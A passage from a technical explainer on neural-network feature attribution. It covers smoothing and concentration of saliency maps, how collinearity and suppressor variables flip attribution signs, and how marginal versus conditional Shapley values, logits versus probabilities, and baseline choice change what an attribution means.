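These gains are partly due to tuning the filter to the same score. On a second measure, which checks whether the attributions of random sets of pixels match the effect of removing them, filtering lowered the score of plain gradients from 0.40 to 0.39 and that of integrated gradients from 0.39 to 0.38. Muzellec and colleagues argue that this measure favours fine-grained maps, since random maps with fine detail scored 0.31 and random smooth ones only 0.14. They also found that a filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the original gradient, which suggests that much of the fine detail was uninformative.

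Attribution maps are sometimes uneven because the network relies on some pixels more than on their neighbours. Herdt and colleagues built smoother versions of image classifiers by replacing every strided convolution except the first with layers that treat neighbouring pixels more evenly and were trained to reproduce the original outputs. The smoother ResNet50 was almost as accurate as the original, at 76.05% against 76.15%. Across the classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoother networks' maps scored 2.14% higher when the researchers restored the top-ranked pixels first. They also scored 11.8% higher when the researchers deleted those pixels first, but a higher score is worse in the deletion test. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original networks do use neighbouring pixels unevenly. If so, smoothing their maps would hide that unevenness.

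### Are concentrated maps more faithful?

Many faithfulness tests use only the ranking of the attributions. They remove the highest-ranked parts first and record how fast the output falls. Concentration can change without affecting this ranking. In the ten-position example, squaring the absolute attributions raises the top-two share from 55% to 78% and the Gini coefficient from 0.51 to 0.70 but keeps the order, so a test based on that order would give both maps the same score. Any link between concentration and faithfulness therefore has to come from how particular methods and networks behave.

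Caicedo and colleagues compared four heat-map methods for image classifiers and found that the most concentrated maps were on average the least faithful. They tested four networks on three sets of images, with 200 images for each combination. To measure faithfulness, they divided each image into patches, masked those with the highest attribution first, and measured how much the predicted probability of the class fell. A larger drop gives a higher score.

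Eigen-CAM was the sparsest method, with an average sparseness of 0.69. Grad-CAM, a widely used method that weights each channel by its average gradient, averaged 0.45. But Eigen-CAM had the lowest average deletion score of the four methods, at 0.582, while Grad-CAM had the highest, at 0.614. Eigen-CAM's deletion score was the lowest in 10 of the 12 combinations, though it was the highest when ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-10 images.

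A likely reason is that Eigen-CAM follows the main pattern of variation in the activations and does not use the gradient of the class score, so it can highlight a small, very active region that has little to do with the class. The methods differ in more than concentration, so the comparison doesn't show that concentration itself reduces faithfulness.

Trędowicz and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in video classifiers. Their method, READ, works on networks that process a video as a sequence and carry information forward in a fixed-size state. It traces the final state back to patches of individual frames. In the table, faithfulness is the score from restoring the top-ranked patches first minus the score from removing them first, so higher is better. The last three columns are video datasets, and the faithfulness scores come from the middle of three model sizes.

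| Method | Cells holding half the attribution | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 1.9–2.8% | 0.390 | 0.452 | 0.547 |
| MambaLRP | 6.6–8.6% | 0.474 | 0.547 | 0.610 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.8–12.2% | 0.217 | 0.245 | 0.265 |
| Layer-CAM | 17.3–17.6% | 0.302 | 0.258 | 0.243 |
| Fixed centre | 36.4% | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.006 |

READ's maps were by far the most concentrated, but MambaLRP's were more faithful on all three sets. Both did much better than the two more diffuse attribution methods. When the researchers ranked whole frames instead of patches, READ did better than MambaLRP on Kinetics-400 and COIN.

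Part of READ's concentration comes from steps its designers added. It keeps only the 96 most heavily weighted channels in each block, and it shrinks a patch's attribution when blocks disagree about its sign. If two blocks contribute +3 and −2, the net attribution is 1 and the total magnitude is 5, so READ multiplies the net by (1/5)², leaving 0.04. Weakening this shrinkage generally improved faithfulness when the researchers masked patches, but it made the patch rankings less faithful when they removed patches from the sequence entirely.

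The fixed-centre map in the last row is a control that highlights the middle of the frame regardless of the video or network. It received a perfect score for contiguity, the fraction of highlighted cells that touch another highlighted cell, so a tidy-looking map need not contain any information about the network. This control is diffuse, but a map that always put all its attribution on one fixed cell would be just as uninformative and would get the best possible concentration score.

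In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) report a case where tighter maps were less faithful. They trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs and compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradient separately at each position. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted closely around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. On 200 test images, the broader maps scored better on every measure.

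| Map | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Average loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% |
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | Not measured |

For the last column, Ahmed and Syfullah multiplied each image by its map and recorded how much confidence the network lost. They concluded that the network uses the whole hand, so the tight maps left out evidence that it needed. Part of the average loss arises because a tight map blacks out more of the image. The deletion and insertion scores don't have this problem because they depend only on the order of the pixels. Ahmed and Syfullah judged the tightness of the maps by eye and did not measure how much more concentrated one set was.

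Sparse explanations are useful because a person can check ten highlighted positions much more easily than a thousand faint ones. They can also be accurate, since some networks depend on only a few inputs. If only one weight in a linear model is nonzero, for example, the correct attribution has one nonzero entry.

Suwal and colleagues found that attribution maps can become more concentrated and more faithful at the same time. They removed the smallest 10% to 70% of the weights in an image classifier, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the network. Attribution became more concentrated, while accuracy stayed between 83.08% and 85.58%, compared with 84.15% for the full network. For the plain gradient, removing 10% to 20% of the weights also made the maps more faithful. Because the network had changed, the more concentrated maps may reflect a network that relied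 on fewer features.

But for integrated gradients, concentration and faithfulness peaked at different amounts of pruning. The maps were most concentrated with about 20% of the weights removed, when their faithfulness had barely changed. They were most faithful with 50% to 70% removed, when they looked noisier again. The study covered one architecture and ten image classes, so the best amount of pruning may differ for other models and images.

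## How can correlated features reverse the sign of an attribution?

Hilton and colleagues suspected that the buzzsaw in CoinRun had both positive and negative attribution because of collinearity. Features are collinear when they are so strongly correlated that their separate weights are poorly determined. *Understanding RL Vision* illustrates this with a toy example involving coins and long walls.

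### Coins and walls

Suppose the value function should rise by two percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, and the network adds a points for a visible coin and b points for a visible long wall. If the two always appear together, training constrains only their sum, a + b = 2. A network could learn +1 and +1, or +3 and −1. Both solutions make the same predictions on every ordinary level, so training gives no reason to prefer either.

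The attributions differ, however. Both networks are linear in these features, so integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each feature its weight times its activation. In the second network, the coin gets +3 and the wall gets −1. The −1 is accurate about the network, because deleting the wall's activation would raise the value by one point. It doesn't show that walls are bad for the player in the game.

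The two networks would give different outputs only on unfamiliar levels. A coin without a wall would add one point in the first network and three in the second. A wall without a coin would add one point in the first and subtract one in the second.

### How correlation makes weights uncertain

Perfect correlation is rare, but a strong correlation has a similar effect. Take n examples of y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise, where the noise is independent between examples and has variance s². Scale both features to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be their correlation. The least-squares estimates of the weights minimize the sum of squared errors, and their covariance matrix is s²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X has one row per example and one column per feature.

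In this case XᵀX has n in both diagonal entries and nr in the other two. Inverting it gives

Var(ŵ₁) = Var(ŵ₂) = s² / (n(1 − r²))

Cov(ŵ₁, ŵ₂) = −r s² / (n(1 − r²))

The variance of the sum of the weights is the two variances plus twice the covariance. For the difference, the covariance term is subtracted instead. After cancelling,

Var(ŵ₁ + ŵ₂) = 2s² / (n(1 + r))

Var(ŵ₁ − ŵ₂) = 2s² / (n(1 − r))

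As r approaches 1, the variance of the sum falls towards s²/n while the variance of the difference grows without limit. The data determine the features' combined effect but not how to divide it between them. The table shows the result when both true weights are 1, s²/n is 0.1 and the noise is normally distributed.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of each weight | Standard deviation of the sum | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that a given weight is negative |
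|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 0.32 | 4.47 | 33% |

At r = 0.95, the two weights are almost never both negative, so about 32% of fits have exactly one negative weight. For example, estimates of 3 and −1 have the correct sum of 2, but their difference of 4 is two standard deviations from the true difference of zero.

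More data shrinks all of these numbers. With a hundred times as many examples, each weight at r = 0.95 has a standard deviation of 0.10, and a negative estimate is practically impossible. The CoinRun agent trained on a great many frames. Successive frames are similar, so they contain less information than independent examples would, but there are still enough of them that noise alone could reverse a sign only if the features were almost perfectly correlated.

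### Why collinearity does not force a reversal

When two features are identical, ordinary training tends to give them equal weights. The error has the same slope with respect to both weights, so each step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount and their difference stays constant. If both weights start at zero, they reach +1 and +1. This solution also has the smallest sum of squared weights, 2, compared with 10 for +3 and −1.

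The weights would have to start 4 apart to finish at +3 and −1. Small random starting values are too close together for this. For example, weights that start at 0.1 and −0.1 finish at 1.1 and 0.9. Unequal activations don't reverse a sign either. If the wall's activation is always twice the coin's, training from zero gives the coin an attribution of 0.4 and the wall 1.6.

Collinearity therefore makes a reversed sign possible but doesn't produce one by itself. One possible cause is noise combined with long training. When r is 0.95, gradient descent learns the difference between the weights 39 times more slowly than their sum, so the weights stay close together at first and drift apart later as the model fits the noise. A penalty on large weights counteracts this. Adding 0.05(w₁² + w₂²) to the mean squared error halves the estimated difference but reduces the sum by only 2.5%. In the example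 above, the penalty lowers the chance that a given weight is negative from 16% to about 3%.

The negative weight could also come from a small but real difference between the features. Suppose a few frames show a coin without a wall, and the correct increase in those frames is three points. Then weights of +3 and −1 are the only exact fit, and a network that trains for long enough will reach them. The negative weight would reflect a rare pattern in the data.

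Nonlinearity can also reverse a sign without any negative weight on a single feature. Let c and w be the activations of the coin and wall detectors, and suppose the later layers compute 2(c + w − cw). This adds two points when either object is present and still two when both are. With both activations at 1, integrated gradients give each feature +1. But if the coin's activation is 1 and the wall's is 3, the coin gets

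1 · ∫₀¹ 2(1 − 3α) dα = −1

and the wall gets +3. The formula treats the two features identically, and the output is still two points. Only the strength of one activation has changed.

Some evidence from CoinRun favours a nonlinear account. With fixed weights, a coin would receive the same attribution wherever it appeared, but coins generally lost their positive attribution when the game was modified to place them randomly. Either the later layers combine the coin with its surroundings, or the modified game changed how strongly the detector responded.

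### Correlations from the agent's own behaviour

Hilton and colleagues say the correlations come partly from the level generator and partly from the agent, whose play produces its training data. An agent that has learned to jump over buzzsaws is usually in the air when one is directly beneath it, so the buzzsaw's position predicts the shade of the vertical speed square. Frames that break this pattern come from failed jumps, which become rarer as the agent improves. Features that were easy to separate early in training can therefore become collinear later.

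Another, simpler explanation for the buzzsaw with both positive and negative attribution is that the agent may already have passed it. The agent always appears in the centre of the frame and has to travel right to reach the coin, and this buzzsaw is towards the left. A buzzsaw behind the agent is a sign of progress, so some positive attribution would be reasonable. Comparing the attributions of buzzsaws ahead of the agent with those behind it would test this explanation.

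### Suppressor variables

The best possible model sometimes gives a feature a surprising weight. Suppose x₁ = z + d, where z is the signal that the model has to recover and d is unrelated noise, and a second feature measures only the noise, x₂ = d. Then z = x₁ − x₂ exactly, so the best model gives x₂ a weight of −1, even though x₂ is useless for predicting z on its own. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. Unlike under collinearity, where many pairs of weights fit about equally well, only one pair fits well here, and more data makes the negative weight more certain.

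With a zero baseline, the suppressor's attribution is −d, which is positive whenever the noise is negative. If the noise averages zero, the attribution does too, but its typical size is not zero. But in a linear readout of ReLU activations, the attribution is either zero or has the same sign as the weight.

Suppression could also explain the CoinRun buzzsaw, since one of the hallucinations was a false alarm by the buzzsaw detector. If backgrounds tend to activate two neighbouring positions and real buzzsaws activate mainly one, subtracting one activation from the other would remove false alarms and give the two positions opposite signs. Hilton and colleagues did not consider this possibility.

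The problem is well known in brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers on many recording channels and then interpret the weights. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warns that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue. In one of its examples, the average of x₁ is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the average of x₂ is zero in both. In the sample, x₁ has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and x₂ only 0.04. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so the best linear classifier cancels some of it by adding the channels, with twice as much weight on x₂. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. A suppressor like x₂ can therefore have a larger positive weight than the only informative feature.

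As a remedy, Haufe and colleagues replace each weight with a quantity proportional to the covariance between that feature and the model's output. In the first example, the output z has no covariance with x₂, so the suppressor gets zero. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the transformation to brain recordings but uses only the magnitudes, because regularization, correlations between sources and the choice of class labels can still affect the signs.

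### Which methods credit a suppressor?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common methods do in a problem with two features. The first feature is the class label, +1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation σ₁. The second is pure noise with standard deviation σ₂, and the two noises have correlation ρ. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

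w₂ / w₁ = −ρσ₁ / σ₂

With ρ = 0.8, σ₁² = 0.8 and σ₂² = 0.5, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is about as large as the informative feature's but has the opposite sign. With ρ = −0.8, σ₁² = 1 and σ₂² = 0.15, the weights scaled to unit length are 0.44 for the informative feature and 0.90 for the suppressor.

Most of the methods studied give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever ρ is not zero. These include gradients, integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. The published formula for integrated gradients is incorrect for a linear model because it contains squared feature values. The correct attribution is the weight times the feature's change from the baseline, which also gives the suppressor a nonzero score.

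Removing features also fails to show that the suppressor is uninformative. For the first set of values above, the formulas of Wilming and colleagues imply that setting the suppressor's weight to zero raises the mean squared error by 0.25, compared with 1.02 for the informative feature. A faithfulness test based on removal would therefore score a map higher for highlighting the suppressor.

The methods that give the suppressor an attribution of exactly zero, including the covariance method, all use correlations in the training data. Using them is not enough, however, because one version of Shapley values also uses them but still gives the suppressor a nonzero attribution.

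It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, took resting brain activity from 38 electrodes in one patient and added an artificial signal to some channels in half of the experimental conditions. They trained two kinds of linear classifier to tell the conditions apart. Channels without the signal received misleadingly high weights only when the signal was weak, and they rarely ranked among the top ten. Testing each channel separately also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong.

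This suggests that real recordings do not always produce large suppressor weights. However, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary the between-channel correlations that create suppressors. Their classifiers also differ from the one Wilming and colleagues analysed, in which the ratio of the weights does not depend on signal strength.

### Suppressors in nonlinear models

In a nonlinear model, a suppressor's local weight can change sign from one input to the next. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with two independent signals, z₁ and z₂, and a noise source d. The model's inputs are x₁ = z₁ + d, x₂ = z₂ − d and x₃ = d, and its task is to predict whether z₁z₂ is positive. It can compute the product as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The slope of this expression with respect to the suppressor, x₃, is z₁ − z₂,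 which is positive when z₁ > z₂ and negative when z₁ < z₂.

Their method, PatternLocal, extends the covariance remedy to such models. It first fits a linear approximation to the network around one input. It then replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the approximation's output, counting training examples near the input more heavily. In a simulation of the three-feature problem, PatternLocal reduced the suppressor's attribution almost to zero, while gradients and LIME gave it a substantial share.

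The results were mixed on larger problems. The researchers trained networks on synthetic images of block shapes, where they knew which pixels distinguished the classes. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and also when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes on a correlated background, simple edge detectors that don't use the network did as well or better.

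The second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. In the table, distance is how far the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, and the other measure is the share of attribution outside them. Lower is better for both. The last two columns include only the parts of the image with an importance above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside lesions, whole map | Distance, top parts | Share outside lesions, top parts |
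|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% | 0.102 | 82.7% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% | 0.196 | 97.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% | 0.166 | 53.8% |

Across whole maps, integrated gradients did better on both measures. PatternLocal had the shortest distance only after the researchers discarded everything below the threshold, and even then more of its attribution fell outside the lesions. These figures do not support Gjølbye and colleagues' conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods. PatternLocal and LIME used image patches instead of single pixels, which may explain part of the gap.

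Another approach is to transform the data before training to remove the correlations. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) applied five such transformations to small images of block shapes, trained networks on the results and tested 16 attribution methods. With the three best transformations, the maps were on average almost as accurate as those for images with uncorrelated backgrounds, but the benefit varied widely between methods and networks.

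Cholesky whitening, one of the weaker transformations, processes the pixels in order and removes from each the part that is correlated with earlier pixels. In the signal-and-noise example, the result depends on this order. If z and d have equal variance and x₂ comes first, removing its contribution from x₁ leaves only the signal z. If x₁ comes first, the second feature becomes (d − z)/2, which now contains the signal with a reversed sign. Decorrelation can thus turn a suppressor into an informative feature, and attribution to the new feature no longer describes the original one.

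### Is crediting a suppressor an error?

The effect of x₂ on the output depends on how x₂ changes. If the noise increases by 1, x₁ and x₂ both increase by 1, so the output x₁ − x₂ stays the same. If only x₂ increases by 1, the output falls by 1. The output therefore doesn't depend on the noise, even though it depends on x₂ as strongly as on x₁.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) regard credit to suppressors as a serious defect. They argue that when people use attributions to find faults in models, discover relationships in data or choose interventions, a feature should receive credit only if it is statistically associated with the target. For example, a hiring model might put weight on a protected attribute such as sex to remove that attribute's influence from another feature. An auditor who saw only the attribution could mistake this for discrimination.

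*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example in which blood glucose is 85 plus 0.4 times the grams of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake is independent of diabetes, which affects 15% of patients. Yet for a patient with a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99.9% after 10 grams of carbohydrate and 0.04% after 100 grams, because the large breakfast accounts for the high reading. Carbohydrate therefore gets negative attribution when it is high, and a reader could wrongly conclude that eating more protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose a modified Shapley value that gives carbohydrate zero attribution, but computing it requires knowing which variables cause which.

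The argument for crediting suppressors is based on what the model computes rather than on facts about the world. Sundararajan and colleagues require a method to give a feature nonzero attribution if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the output changes. The output of x₁ − x₂ falls from 1 to 0 between (1, 0) and (1, 1), so giving x₂ zero attribution would break this rule. Haufe and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that a developer who wants to prune unused features needs to know every feature the model uses.

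Requiring each feature to be associated with the target also excludes too many features. In the three-feature problem above, neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is associated with whether z₁z₂ is positive, so none of the three features would get credit under this rule. Martin and Haufe likewise argue that studying features one at a time misses information that features carry only in combination.

The negative attribution to a suppressor therefore correctly describes the model's function but is misleading as evidence about the target. *Feature salience* (2026) considers an image classifier that uses a watermark only to cancel unwanted variation. Removing the watermark's influence could make this classifier less accurate, whereas a classifier that uses the watermark as a shortcut to the label may need correcting. Attribution can highlight the watermark in both cases, so a developer also has to check whether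 the watermark predicts the label in the training data.

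## How does the sign depend on the question being asked?

The dispute over suppressors is partly about whether an attribution should describe the model or the world. Even when an attribution describes the model, a feature's sign can depend on how the method treats absent features, which output it divides among the features and which baseline it uses. For the same network and input, a feature can therefore correctly have a positive sign for one question and a negative sign for another.

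### Two ways to leave a feature out

Computing v(S), the output with only the features in the set S present, requires values to stand in for the absent ones. The usual solution is to draw them from data and average the outputs. Marginal Shapley values, also called interventional, draw the absent features without regard to the present ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Here x_S holds the observed values of the present features and X_R the randomly drawn values of the rest. Conditional Shapley values, also called observational, draw only from cases that match the present features:

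v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose a model uses height and weight, the person is tall, and weight is absent. The marginal version averages over everyone's weight, while the conditional version averages over the weights of people who are equally tall. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

A linear model with two features shows how they can differ. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. Both versions give v(∅) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so any difference comes from the cases with one feature present. In the marginal version the absent feature averages zero, which gives

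v({1}) = w₁x₁ and v({2}) = w₂x₂

In the conditional version, knowing x₁ changes the expected value of x₂ from 0 to rx₁, and the reverse holds for x₂. Hence

v({1}) = w₁x₁ + rw₂x₁ and v({2}) = w₂x₂ + rw₁x₂

Averaging feature 1's credit over both orders gives just w₁x₁ in the marginal version. In the conditional version it gives

φ₁ = w₁x₁ + (r/2)(w₂x₁ − w₁x₂)

with the labels exchanged for φ₂. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the same formula.

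A network could learn the weights 3 and −1 for a coin and a wall that nearly always appear together. If both features equal 1 and their correlation r is 0.95, the marginal values are 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, and the conditional values are 1.1 and 0.9. Both pairs sum to the output of 2, but the wall's value changes sign. Its conditional value is −1 + 2r, which is positive whenever r exceeds 0.5.

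The marginal value reflects only the wall's own weight, while the conditional value is positive because a coin is usually present when a wall is. Learning about the wall first raises the expected output by 1.85, and learning about it after the coin lowers the expected output by 0.05. The conditional value is the average of these two changes, 0.9.

Different networks can also have nearly the same conditional values. A network with weights of 1 and 1 would have conditional values of 1 and 1, almost the same as those of the network above, and only the marginal values would show the difference.

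### True to the model or true to the data?

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional values are right in general. It recommends marginal values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the process that produced the data. Critics see a serious drawback in each.

Conditional values can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. If w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, with both features at 1 and r = 0.95, the output is 2 and the unused feature gets an attribution of 0.95. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it got substantial conditional attribution because it is correlated with the inputs. This would mislead someone debugging the model,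 but it could help an auditor, because a model can rely on a sensitive attribute through correlated features even after its developers have removed the attribute.

Marginal values have the opposite problem, since they depend on the model's output for unrealistic inputs. In Rozenfeld's example, drawing age and possession of a driving licence separately can produce a licence holder who is too young to drive. In the coin and wall example, when the coin's value is 1, the wall's value has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.31. But about 16% of marginal draws for the wall are below −1, more than six standard deviations under that mean. Such draws do no harm in a linear model, whose weights are the same everywhere. A neural network's output for them may be almost arbitrary, because training didn't include inputs like these, and the sign of a marginal value can depend on that output.

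Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem that better data or better extrapolation could reduce, but considers the flaw in conditional values fundamental. With two features, the conditional value averages two causal analyses, one in which the first feature causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. Rozenfeld concludes that using conditional values means mistaking correlation for causation, and that people should avoid them.

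The objection is sound if a reader takes a conditional value to be a causal effect. But a conditional value can also describe how much learning a feature changes the expected prediction, which requires no causal assumptions. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, accept both conditional and marginal values on these grounds. They also limit the causal reading of marginal values, because the intervention changes the numbers entering the model, not the things those numbers represent.

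The 2020 paper tested each version on a task chosen to suit it. For the marginal version, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with their averages, one at a time, and recorded the change in the predicted log odds of default. Ranking by marginal values reduced the predicted risk much faster. This result follows almost directly from the algebra. In a linear model, a feature's marginal value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature moves to the average. Real applicants may be unable to change one feature without changing others.

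For the conditional version, the researchers used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model with a penalty that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. The rankings used average magnitudes, so the experiment did not test whether conditional signs are more accurate.

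Changing the model worked about as well. When the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, whose penalty spreads weight across correlated features, marginal values recovered more of the genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours. Conditional values are hard to compute because few cases match a given combination of features exactly, so researchers usually have to model the data as well as the network.

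The term "Shapley value" can refer to either the marginal or the conditional version. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular program for models built from decision trees, use marginal values by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Two analysts could therefore report opposite signs for the same feature and both be correct.

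### Logits and probabilities

A classifier usually computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities p with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Researchers attribute both logits and probabilities, and a feature's attribution can be positive for one and negative for the other. Suppose a classifier gives equal logits to three classes, cat, fox and wolf, so each has a probability of 0.33. A pointed ear then adds 1 to the cat logit and 2 to each of the others. The ear's attribution is +1 for the cat logit but negative for the cat probability, which falls to e / (e + 2e²), or 0.16.

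Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient that explains the reversal. It can be written as

∂p_c/∂x = p_c (∂z_c/∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x)

A small increase in a feature raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's logit by more than the average increase across all classes, weighted by their probabilities. When the logits are equal, the ear's slope for the cat logit is 1 and the weighted average is 5/3, so a small increase in the ear feature lowers the cat probability. Similarly, Cai (2025) shows in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that the heat map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the heat maps for logits.

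The sign of a logit attribution can depend on a quantity that doesn't affect the probabilities. If the ear lowered all three logits by a further 2, its contributions would be −1, 0 and 0. Every probability would stay the same, but the ear's attribution for the cat logit would change from +1 to −1. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it would be the same for both networks. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem in an image classifier. It adds the same term to every logit, based on activations in one corner of the last pooling layer. This badly distorts the logit heat maps but leaves the probability heat maps unchanged.

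Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities for this reason. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM that use the gradient at a single point, because the gradient of a probability almost vanishes when the network is very confident. The logarithm of the probability is a possible compromise. Its gradient has the same sign as the probability's but lacks the factor p_c. In their preliminary tests, however, using the logarithm rarely changed the maps noticeably.

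None of this can explain the signs in CoinRun, because Hilton and colleagues attributed the value function, a single number that does not pass through a softmax. It could matter for attributions to the agent's nine action probabilities, because an increase in one must be offset by decreases in others.

The sign can also depend on which of the agent's outputs is being explained. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes between explaining what an agent does, what reward it obtains and what reward it predicts. The CoinRun attributions explain predicted reward. A buzzsaw just ahead might lower the predicted reward and raise the probability of jumping, in which case its attribution should be negative for the predicted reward and positive for jumping.

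In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) extended the conditions that define Shapley values to models with several outputs. They proved that the only method satisfying all of these conditions computes a separate attribution for each output, so combining the outputs does not produce a single correct sign.

### Moving the baseline past the feature

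Suppose a model adds 0.1 to a risk score for every year of age. For a person aged 50, age has an attribution of (50 − 40) × 0.1 = +1 with a baseline of 40, and (50 − 60) × 0.1 = −1 with a baseline of 60. The sign changes only because the person is compared with a different age. The sign of a marginal Shapley value also depends on the comparison, which is set by the group that supplies the replacement values. The person's age would get +1 if that group were workers with an average age of 40, and −2 if it were pensioners with an average age of 70.

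A default baseline of zero may not represent the absence of a feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of blood sugar, where a level of zero would be fatal. With a zero baseline, a patient with that level would get no attribution for it. The sign can also be misleading at more realistic levels. Suppose the predicted risk is 0 at a level of 100 and rises by 1 for every 10 units in either direction. A patient with a dangerously low level of 50 has a risk of 5. With a baseline of 100, the low level contributes +5. With a baseline of zero, where the risk is 10, it contributes −5 and appears to protect the patient.

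The meaning of a zero baseline can also depend on how the data is coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model that includes a person's sex. With a zero baseline, a man's sex has an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1 and the model is adjusted to make the same predictions. Using the average as the baseline removes this discrepancy, although the average of a 0-or-1 feature is a value no real person has.

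People also disagree about the best baseline for images. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, favour a black image because pixel values are measured from zero. But a black baseline gives no attribution to black pixels, even when they are part of the object. Sarpong and Commey consider zero almost always the wrong choice for images. Cui and Fan also point out that an object detector still produces boxes and class scores when its input is black, so attributions with that baseline explain the difference from those outputs, not from zero.

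The hidden-layer activations in CoinRun are never negative, so with a baseline of zero the factor in front of the integral can't be negative. Any nonzero attribution therefore has the same sign as the average gradient along the path. The opposite signs on the buzzsaw must come from average gradients with opposite signs, because no activation can be below its baseline.

A different baseline could still have changed either sign. If the baseline is the average activation, for example, a detector that lowers the value gets positive attribution wherever it is less active than average.

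### Wording that matches the choice

Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report the output, the baseline and how they treated absent features along with any attribution. They also recommend reporting how the display treats signs, since many heat maps discard them. Standard Grad-CAM sets negative regions to zero, whereas *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots absolute values. A region that lowers a score can therefore be blank in one map and bright in the other.

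The table gives wording that would be accurate for the examples above.

| Choice | Attribution | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | Wall: −1 | Giving the model this wall value instead of an average one lowers its output by 1. |
| Conditional Shapley value | Wall: +0.9 | Learning the wall's value raises the expected output by 0.9, averaged over learning it before and after the coin's. |
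| Logit | Ear: +1 | The ear raises the cat logit by 1. |
| Probability | Ear: −0.18 | The ear makes a cat less probable relative to a fox or a wolf. |
| Baseline of 40 | Age: +1 | Being 50 instead of 40 raises the risk score by 1. |
| Baseline of 60 | Age: −1 | Being 50 instead of 60 lowers the risk score by 1. |

In CoinRun, the buzzsaw channel contributed positively to the predicted reward at one position and negatively at a neighbouring one, compared with zero activation throughout layer 2b.

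## Does an attribution survive retraining the network?

The sign of an attribution can depend on the baseline or the chosen output even when the network stays the same. Retraining also changes the network, because training usually involves random numbers, such as the starting weights. A second run on the same data therefore produces a different network that may be just as accurate. If the two networks have different attributions, someone who sees only one network's attributions may mistake an effect of this randomness for a fact about the data.

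### Equally accurate models with opposite rankings

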